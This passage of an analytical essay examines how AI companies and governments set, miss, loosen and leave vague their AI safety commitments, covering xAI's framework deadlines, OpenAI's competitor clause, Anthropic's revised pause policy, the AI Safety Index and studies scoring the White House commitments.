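In the same draft, xAI planned to release an updated version "within three months", or by 10 May 2025. It missed that date. The Midas Project noticed, and press reports followed within days, including *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). xAI's next version is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

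The coverage in May made the lapse public, but it is hard to tell whether it made xAI act sooner. The August version was not the one xAI had described, and xAI had not simply replaced each "X%" in the draft with a number. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* considered the loss of the draft's thresholds the biggest change. Model Republic found one clear risk threshold in the August version and called it more complete than the draft, which it said had consisted largely of placeholders.

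xAI's next revision came more promptly. xAI updated its framework again on 30 December 2025, stating that it complied with California's law on frontier AI, which took effect two days later. The company had missed a date it set for itself by more than three months, and it was early for one that a legislature had set. One company is a small sample, and the December task was easier because xAI already had a framework to revise. But the Future of Life Institute noticed something similar more widely: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Laws also set deadlines for individual reports, some as short as 24 hours.

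### Dates in US government orders

Governments also set deadlines for their own AI work, and they usually name the agency responsible. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, identified 45 requirements in two executive orders on AI from President Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out these requirements and found it for fewer than 40%.

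If an agency had done the work but published nothing, this study would have counted that against the government, just as studies of safety frameworks count a company's silence against it. This problem is smaller for the inventories of AI use that Trump ordered agencies to prepare in December 2020, because agencies had to publish them where practicable. Nearly half of the agencies that Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

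This duty had both an owner and a time limit. A council of chief information officers had 60 days to issue guidance, and each agency then had 180 days after the guidance was complete to prepare its inventory. The agencies' deadline therefore depended on an event, and any delay at the council would have pushed it back. But the council was a named body with its own deadline, so the arrangement was much clearer than most company promises. Many agencies still failed to comply. Lawrence, Cui and Ho attribute such failures largely to the bureaucracy's lack of capacity, which setting a deadline does not fix.

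President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied even more on deadlines. Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements in it for a public tracker, most of them due within a year. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than 100 in all, on schedule.

That record looks far better than the one for the earlier orders, but Lawrence, Cui and Ho counted what outsiders could verify for those orders, while the White House counted what agencies reported to it. When the Stanford researchers reviewed the first 90 days of Biden's order, they could not confirm from public documents everything that the White House had called complete. Dates and named agencies also cannot explain much of the difference, because many tasks in the earlier orders had them too. Biden's White House gave the order a lot of attention and regularly announced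 its progress, which may have mattered more.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The reports and guidance that agencies had already published under it remained, although a new administration could stop using them. The Commerce Department's duty to require developers to report on their largest training runs ended with the order. Short deadlines therefore let agencies finish one-off tasks before the presidency changed hands, but could not protect ongoing work. The AI inventories lasted longer because Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

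Three days after the revocation, Trump gave a group of senior advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan, which made it due on 22 July. The White House published it on 23 July. This task had a deadline and specific officials responsible for it, and the president who set it was still in office and wanted the result. The plan contains more than 90 actions and names agencies for many of them but rarely gives dates, so outsiders often know which agency to ask about an unfinished action but can rarely tell whether it is late.

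## Safety goals that compete with other goals

Safety work often competes with a launch date. If a company plans to release a model on 1 June but its safety tests need two weeks beyond that date, it can delay the launch or cut the tests short. Priority ambiguity is the room for interpretation in deciding which of several goals comes first. It arises when goals conflict and the company has no rule for ranking them, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

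A company that always launches on time, whether or not it has finished testing, has a clear rule that ranks safety second, so it has no priority ambiguity. Clearer drafting wouldn't help, because the company would have to change its mind about which goal matters more. Outsiders can at least object to such a rule, whereas a company that hasn't ranked the two goals can say that safety is its top priority until the goals conflict.

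A footnote on temporary safeguards in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) ranks safety above convenience for customers. If several options met the safety standard, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. A ranking can also be clear without being absolute. For example, another company might let safety testing delay a launch by up to four weeks and refer longer delays to its board.

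### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o, a new flagship model, to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the team did the tests in one week.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team that assessed catastrophic risks told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them.

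Both accounts could be accurate. A team can run every test on its list and still have no time to follow up a strange result or try a better way of drawing out the model's abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of testing has a 40% chance of revealing a particular flaw. One week finds it 40% of the time, and four weeks find it

1 − 0.6^4 ≈ 87%

of the time. Either way, the company can truthfully say that it tested the model. OpenAI had promised in the White House commitments to test its models before release, but the commitments set no minimum time for it, so the launch date determined how long the tests could take.

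Safety goals can also conflict with each other. Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. This formally loosened a commitment, but it may have produced better tests.

### When a rival releases first

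A competitor's launch can put pressure on a company's safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes that in April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released such a system and judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

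The reasoning is sound for some dangers. An attacker needs only one helpful model, so if a rival's model already provides the help, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request, and its refusals also inconvenience legitimate users. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second AI system that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger regardless of what the first one does.

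OpenAI's conditions reduce priority ambiguity because they rank the goals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards to compete, but it must keep them stronger than its rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met each condition, and it has to compare its safeguards with a rival's, whose details it mostly doesn't know.

That difference matters if two companies have the same clause. Suppose companies A and B each start with a 1% annual chance that their model will enable a catastrophe, and each allows itself to relax its safeguards as long as its risk stays 5% below its rival's. Because neither sees the other's unpublished safeguards, each overestimates the other's risk by a fifth. Company A puts B's risk at 1.2% and relaxes its own safeguards until its risk is

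0.95 × 1.2% = 1.14%

Company B then does the same, starting from A's new level.

| Step | Company that relaxes its safeguards | Its estimate of the rival's risk | Its own actual risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.20% | 1.14% |
| 2 | B | 1.37% | 1.30% |
| 3 | A | 1.56% | 1.48% |
| 4 | B | 1.78% | 1.69% |
| 5 | A | 2.03% | 1.93% |
| 6 | B | 2.31% | 2.19% |

After six steps, both companies are about twice as dangerous as when they started, and each believes it has always been the safer one. If they had estimated each other's risk accurately, neither could have relaxed its safeguards. Safeguards start to weaken once the companies overestimate each other's risk by more than about 5%, the margin they promised to keep.

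OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop this, depending on the baseline the company uses. Each step raises a company's risk by 14% or 30% over its own previous level, which might not seem meaningful, but the whole sequence roughly doubles it. A fixed ceiling would work better. With a limit of 1.5%, company B could not take step 4, whatever it believed about company A.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

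An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, had a much stricter rule. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, which required stronger safeguards. If it could not put those in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.

If those measures were not good enough either, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Poor protection against misuse would block a release but would not by itself stop training. Anthropic expected to need the strongest restrictions only rarely.

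Even this promise had an exception, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to cross one, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. But many people understood the policy as a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did.

Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do from what it thought every company should do. The latest version, 3.4, keeps that structure.

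| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest safeguards | Anthropic requires them of itself | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |
| If Anthropic cannot meet them | It restricts the model, and pauses training if security falls short | It delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Plans for improvement | Safeguards that a model must have before it goes ahead | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
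| Regular public account of risk | Key materials from its assessments of models and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own plans. It recommends that companies with models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons have security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. For its own models of this kind, it plans protections at least as strong as the ones it already uses, applied to more kinds of misuse.

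Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
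- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, because Anthropic then has no lead and not all competitors are safe. Both commitments also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so under version 3.4 Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors. Under version 2.2, by contrast, doubt about a model counted in favour of caution.

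In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in other situations, and the current version of its framework says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It has also promised to say openly when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it uses that comparison to justify going ahead, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation.

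Version 3 therefore ranks the competing goals in the two situations above, but not in the most likely one, in which several companies are close together and at least one is less careful. Anthropic deliberately introduced this priority ambiguity, leaving the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to weigh the risks against the benefits.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced version 3. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models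 were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic also wrote that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet some of its future requirements alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

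Its broadest argument, about collective action, is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Model Republic reports that Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, pointed to the pressure on staff not to find that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since that finding could have forced the company to stop. According to Model Republic, he considered this pressure real but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. A company that faces a smaller penalty for admitting danger may assess its models more honestly. But the same argument applies to any severe automatic penalty, and another solution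 would be for someone outside the company to assess the models.

Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause better than the ambiguity of the thresholds does. Anthropic had already dealt with an ambiguous result in May 2025 by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution. It also still promises to delay if it is far ahead or if its rivals are safe, even though the threshold is just as hard to judge in those situations.

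### Objections to version 3

Some critics objected that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, so the change did not break its written terms, but people may have taken jobs at Anthropic or defended it publicly because of those assurances. Others thought Anthropic should have raised the alarm about the pressures that led it to retreat, instead of treating a lack of political will as a fact it had to work around.

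Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, calling for laws to slow the most advanced AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still described stopping or pausing it altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. GovAI was more sympathetic to Anthropic's change, because it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI had already added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's change.

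In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down, although no rule required it to. Accounts differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that the pause in general releases would last until Anthropic improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and that the company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

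Anthropic also began moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. This is better evidence of its priorities than a statement would be, since those people can no longer work on the next model. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading doesn't show what the delay will cost, but Hermle and Leicht's argument would suggest that investors would punish the delay, and they did not.

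The pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. It is less useful to a competitor deciding whether to slow down too, because Anthropic chose when to begin and will decide in January whether it is satisfied. A rule may follow the pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap included a policy framework on the speed of research. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. A fixed wait of either length would put caution ahead of speed for a set period, and nobody would have to argue for it before each launch.

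### The July 2026 study

On 7 July 2026 several news outlets reported that leading AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said the companies had "quietly backed away" from some protocols.

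Both reported on the summer edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

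It found that four of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous limits. Some cited what competitors were doing. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes.

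The finding counts companies rather than clauses, so it doesn't distinguish a company that reworded a sentence from one that removed a whole procedure. The institute also kept the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers agreed. The word "quietly" doesn't describe Anthropic's main change, which the company announced and explained at length.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
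|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |

Only OpenAI's overall grade fell. The index covers so many topics, from user privacy to whistleblowing, that a company can drop a promise to pause and make up for it in other areas. The four companies also had the four highest grades for their safety frameworks. A company with no published framework, such as DeepSeek, which got an F, had no pledges to weaken.

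Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The institute points out that they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. If every company waits for the others, none will begin a pause, even if they all sincerely support one.

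### Adaptation or retreat

Companies can defend these changes as adaptation. They wrote their first frameworks with little experience of using them, and some rules turned out badly, such as Anthropic's three-month testing schedule. A company that could never loosen a rule would have good reason to write only weak ones. Critics say that companies retreated under competition, making promises when they were easy to keep and withdrawing them as the models that would trigger them came closer. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure its policy "before we reach these higher levels". This timing fits both readings, because a responsible company would fix a bad rule before it applied, but that is also the last chance to drop a good rule without breaking it.

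A useful change log would show the old and new versions of each clause side by side, which version is stricter, and the circumstances of the change, because the new wording alone cannot settle the question.

| What the log would record | Suggests adaptation | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change | A test result, or a safeguard that did not work | A rival's release |
| When someone first proposed it | Before any model came near the old limit | As a model approached it |
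| What the old rule would have required next | No change to current plans | A delay to a planned launch |
| What the company would do if it had no rivals | Make the same change | Keep the old rule |
| What would bring the old rule back | A stated finding or event | Nothing |

A company could have mixed answers. It could also have a good reason to respond to competition, if pausing while rivals continued would leave the least careful developers in the lead. But outsiders would need different evidence to check that claim about rivals than to check a claim that a test had failed.

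The row about rivals can already be filled in for Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company still promises to delay if it is far enough ahead. The longer testing interval looks more like adaptation, because Anthropic identified a problem with the old schedule that would have existed even without competitors.

Anthropic already publishes some of what such a log needs. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that it has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to develop an internal method for getting past Anthropic's safeguards that would match the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, and completed it on 6 October. Its policy's change log is less consistent. The July 2026 entry lists five fairly small changes and gives reasons for most of them. The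 entry for the February rewrite, which removed the promise to pause, is two sentences long and links to a summary.

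## Why commitments are left vague

A change log can show when a company loosened a commitment, but many commitments were vague from the start. The people who wrote them may not have known enough to be precise. If so, companies would probably make the wording more precise as they learn more. The writers may instead have needed support from people who wanted different things, in which case the text would probably be vaguest where the signatories disagreed most. Or they may have wanted credit for a commitment without changing what the company did. Outsiders would then see new policies, committees and job titles, but the company would test and launch its models as before.

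Honest uncertainty, bargaining and symbolic compliance can all shape the same document, but more research would resolve only the uncertainty. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) describes a distinction that the organisation theorists James March and Karl Weick made between uncertainty, a lack of information, and ambiguity, a lack of clear meaning. For example, it is uncertain whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and a laboratory trial could help to settle that. The word "severe" is ambiguous, so people can settle whether 500 deaths are "severe" only by agreeing on what the word means.

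### Ambiguity on purpose

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well people in organisations communicate, because they often have conflicting goals that an ambiguous statement may serve better. He called the deliberate use of ambiguity *strategic ambiguity*. It can let people with different views support the same statement, or help an organisation change direction while its members keep a sense of continuity. It can also protect people in strong positions by letting them disown any interpretation that becomes inconvenient.

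Eisenberg thought that specific language could be as ambiguous as loose language, since ambiguity depends on how the audience understands the words as well as on the words themselves. OpenAI promised an exact figure, 20% of its compute, yet many readers understood the promise differently than OpenAI did. This doesn't prove that OpenAI intended the confusion. As Cappellaro and colleagues point out, Eisenberg allowed that people may create ambiguity by accident and take advantage of it later.

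Vague wording can also help negotiators win agreement from people who disagree. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, describes how policymakers who need support from conflicting groups often adopt ambiguous policies that appeal to all of them, or use vague goals to mask contested ones. Cappellaro and colleagues cite a study of a merger in which negotiators removed details about the services at each site from earlier versions of an agreement so that people could sign it comfortably.

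The Seoul commitments look like the product of a similar process. The companies set a deadline for publishing their frameworks, which would be a small burden, but let each company choose its own thresholds, which could block a launch. Earlier drafts would test the bargaining explanation better than the final text, because they could show which details the negotiators removed and who had objected. Bargaining is also harder to detect in a framework that one company writes alone. Its safety and product teams may have argued over the wording, but outsiders see only the final version.

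### Matland's four kinds of implementation

How a vague text is implemented depends partly on how much the people who agreed to it still disagree. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed a model that classifies policies by their ambiguity and the conflict around them. A policy can be ambiguous about its goals or the means of reaching them. Conflict arises when several organisations see a policy as relevant to their interests and have incompatible views of it.

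The table combines Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle's (2021) summary of the model, in *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*, with examples from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*. The last column applies the model to AI.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mainly decides the outcome | Standard example | AI commitment |
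|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Eradicating smallpox | US agencies' inventories of their AI use |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Public transit | Anthropic's promise to pause training, version 2.2 |
| Experimental | High | Low | Which people and organisations take part | Head Start, a US programme for young children | The White House commitment to research societal risks |
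| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | Youth employment agencies | The Seoul promise not to deploy a model "in the extreme" |

The inventories were a clear task that agencies had little reason to oppose. The model predicts that resources will decide whether such a task gets done. Consistent with this, Lawrence, Cui and Ho attributed failures to carry out the AI orders largely to the bureaucracy's lack of capacity.

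Anthropic explicitly promised to pause if its security fell short, but it could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping that promise. Its leaders had the power to rewrite the policy and did so. Because the old wording was clear, critics could say exactly what the company had removed. The old policy was much less clear about what would trigger a pause, so the promise also partly resembles symbolic implementation. Matland allowed for such cases by treating ambiguity and conflict as matters of degree.

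Almost nobody objects to research on societal risks, but the White House commitments do not specify what research would be enough. One company might study discrimination and another the effects of AI on jobs, depending on who works there. This variety is useful if the companies compare results, but it makes compliance hard to judge.

The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high is ambiguous because each company sets its own threshold. It also causes conflict because it could stop a valuable product. The ambiguity-conflict model predicts that the result will vary by company, depending on whether the people who favour caution are stronger than those who favour a launch. Implementation of this kind is called "symbolic", but even a vague promise can start a serious fight if people care about what it stands for.

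*Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation* (Coleman, Billings and colleagues, 2020) defines conflict more broadly, to include incompatible goals within a policy that everyone supports. By that definition, a framework that one company writes alone can contain plenty of conflict. The paper also reports criticisms of the model, including that it does not explain why implementation occurs or predict how the people responsible will behave. The model is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting whether a company will keep a promise.

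Where a policy falls in the model also depends on whom researchers ask. Garashi and colleagues interviewed 56 people about policies for monitoring the safety of medicines. In Kuwait, everyone they interviewed at the national centre that ran the policy said its goals and means were clear, but many people at the drug companies that had to follow it disagreed. People who write an AI safety framework could also overestimate how clear it is. They know what they meant, so they may not notice how many other readings their words allow.

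### When organisations define their own compliance

A vague rule also lets the organisations it covers decide what compliance means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this process in a 1992 article on American civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination but did not clearly define it. Employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

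Many employers responded to the law by creating internal structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman argued that these structures symbolized attention to the law. Employers can point to an office and describe it to a court much more easily than they can demonstrate fairness in thousands of hiring and pay decisions.

A symbolic structure can still be useful. Edelman wrote in the summary of a later research project, published by Grantome, that earlier research revealed little about how such structures affected an organisation's culture or whether they led employees to assert their rights. An office set up mainly for show might hire people who take its stated purpose seriously. It might also keep complaints from reaching court.

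AI companies are in a similar position when they write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds. A safety committee, a named officer and a long policy document all show that a company is paying attention to risk. To find out whether these measures change anything, an outsider would need to know how often the committee has delayed a launch, extended a test or had its advice rejected. If a committee has approved every launch on schedule for three years, it may be symbolic, or every model may have been safe. Its records of disagreements would help an outsider tell which.

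OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the compute it expected. This case is the closest known example of symbolic compliance in AI, although OpenAI maintains that it kept its promise.

### The case for leaving room

Vague wording has real advantages, beginning with agreement. Suppose 16 companies are negotiating and all of them must sign. Each has a 90% chance of accepting a text with a specific limit, and a 99% chance of accepting one that leaves the limit open. If their decisions are independent, the chances of agreement are

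specific limit: 0.90^16 ≈ 19%

open limit: 0.99^16 ≈ 85%

The open text is better if it would achieve more than about 22% of what the specific one would (0.19 / 0.85). This advantage shrinks if the negotiators don't need every company to accept, because they could expect about 14 of the 16 to accept the specific limit. But those 14 might not want to be bound while two rivals remained free to go ahead.

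Exact rules can also commit a company to a bad measure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, which often neglects conditions outside the model, such as who might want to misuse it. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, a model could become more dangerous while its test score stayed the same. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that when rules sort AI systems into categories, companies may game the definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. If a company has to stop at a score of 50% and its model scores 48%, it has a reason not to try too hard to draw out the model's abilities. A general duty to prevent severe harm sets no score for the company to stay below.

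Vague commitments also let a company change its approach as it learns, which matters most for dangers that no model has yet posed. A company held to its first guess about how to test for such a danger might spend its time on the wrong test. *Ambiguity in public sector performance measurement*, by Oppi, Campanale and Cinquini, cites earlier research in which ambiguous goals gave public organisations the flexibility to adapt to change and helped people with different tasks to work together.

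The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the arguments for them. Oppi and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on ambiguity in public-sector performance and found none that investigated the possible advantages of relying on it. Cappellaro and colleagues conclude from studies of other organisations that strategic ambiguity helps to launch a change but is less effective during implementation, when people need more precise goals. In one study they cite, on responsible investment, framing the issue very ambiguously gave a "false impression of progress", inhibited real changes and hid disagreements. This is a worrying precedent for AI safety, where companies also publicly promise to be responsible and largely decide for themselves what that means.

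England's Vanguard programme shows how hard it can be to turn local learning into a common standard. From 2015 it funded 50 local projects to join up health and social care. Officials said that "one size will not fit all" and left local teams to work out the details, but they also wanted the projects to produce "simple standard approaches and products" that could spread quickly. Coleman and colleagues, who analysed the programme's documents and interviewed 29 people at national level, questioned whether it was appropriate to expect standard products under those conditions. They suggested spreading design principles instead.

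In Seoul, governments similarly asked companies to set their own thresholds while 27 nations worked towards shared ones. The companies' experiments can inform shared thresholds only if the companies record their tests and results in a form that others can compare.

A commitment can set clear limits and still leave room for judgement. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK's approach to nuclear safety, in which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Regulators and operators still have to judge the risks in between, but they know the limits of that range. AI companies have less experience of accidents and would find it harder to estimate such small probabilities, but they could still state the limits they are aiming for.

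### How well the explanations fit

If companies leave commitments vague because they are honestly uncertain, their wording should become more precise as they learn more. Some changes to company frameworks fit this prediction, such as the passages Anthropic clarified after its policy's first year. But Anthropic's later trouble defining thresholds shows a weakness in it. New evidence can reveal that a precise rule was wrong, and a company may then have good reason to replace it with a looser one.

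Uncertainty is a poor explanation for other changes. No discovery about AI explains why xAI made notifying law enforcement optional. Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for why Google DeepMind made updates to its safety cases optional, because a company that is unsure about its safeguards has more reason to update its analysis.

Ziosi and colleagues' work also suggests that missing science is only part of the problem. They sort open problems by whether the cause is a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to implement what experts already agree on. Of the seven problems they list in setting the scope and objectives of risk management, they attribute four to implementation, three to poor fit, and none to a lack of scientific consensus, although the description of one includes the phrase "persistent uncertainty". These problems concern planning,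 so the balance could be different for testing dangerous abilities, where the science is less settled.

Symbolic compliance is also an incomplete explanation, because it predicts the rapid spread of frameworks in 2025 but not the stronger protections that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put on new models that year. Companies that disclose little may have added similar protections or none.

The explanations therefore fit particular clauses better than whole companies. Uncertainty can explain a missing test score, and bargaining can explain why the Seoul signatories set no common threshold, but neither is a good excuse for failing to say who makes a decision.

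### Signs of a provisional commitment

A company that is honestly unsure can write a provisional commitment, which it intends to make more precise later, but a company that wants to avoid being held to specifics can use much the same language. Ziosi and colleagues treat how to stage and revise objectives over time as an open question and deliberately propose no answer. But four features of a clause would help outsiders distinguish the two cases. The table applies them to xAI's draft framework of February 2025, which left the real thresholds for a later version.

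| Sign | Provisional commitment | Evasive commitment | xAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for revision | A calendar date | No date | Within three months, or by 10 May 2025 |
| Named reviser | A person or body with authority to change the text | The company in general | The company in general |
| Open question | What the company still has to find out or decide | A general remark that the science is evolving | Which tests to use and where to set the thresholds |
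| Default until then | A cautious rule that already applies | No rule | None, because the draft covered only future models not yet in development |

xAI's clause does well on the date and the open question. In February a reader could reasonably have taken it for an honest first attempt. Its biggest weakness was the default. If a cautious rule applies until a company finishes its thresholds, every month of delay is inconvenient for the company. If no rule applies, the company can keep releasing models and has little reason to hurry.

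xAI missed its date, and its next version dropped the draft's thresholds instead of settling them. It may have learned that the tests were unsuitable, which would be a good reason to change them, but it could then have explained what it had learned.

That July, xAI released Grok 4 even though the model exceeded the draft's example figures for hacking tests. If xAI had written that those figures would apply by default to every new model until it replaced them, it would have had to strengthen its safeguards, or publicly change the figures before the launch and defend the change.

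Such a default could be too strict, and a badly chosen number might lead a company to delay a harmless model. An early revision date limits such delays. A company can also write a cautious default without knowing the right number, as Anthropic did in version 2.2 of its policy by treating doubtful cases as having crossed the threshold.

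## Do vague commitments go unfulfilled more often?

xAI left its thresholds open, missed its own date for settling them and then dropped them. It is tempting to blame the vague draft, but a company that doesn't want to be bound might write vaguely and also fail to follow through. Clearer wording would then have changed nothing. The argument that vagueness itself leads to failure needs three premises:

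1. AI companies' commitments are ambiguous.
2. Ambiguity makes people less likely to carry out a commitment.
3. What researchers found in government agencies also holds for companies.

The White House commitments provide the best evidence on AI, because 16 companies signed nearly identical text and researchers later checked what each could show it had done to fulfill it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

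*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. The 16 companies received 480 scores in total, based on evidence that is now almost two years old.

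The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
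| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% |

The paper gives two figures for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, does not develop frontier models. In their detailed scores, they gave it all three points for this commitment by default, but in the text they listed it among 11 companies that scored zero.

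Palantir scores 3 of 3: 11 / 48 = 22.9%

Palantir scores 0 of 3: 8 / 48 = 16.7%

Default points had a bigger effect on watermarking. Eight companies got all four points because they did not make audio or image models. Including Palantir's three, 35 of the 256 points companies received were for promises that did not apply to them. Without those cases, the overall average is just under 50% (221/445).

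The scoring itself is good evidence that the commitments are ambiguous. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. That sounds high, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. If both researchers said yes as often as the final scores do, chance alone would produce agreement in

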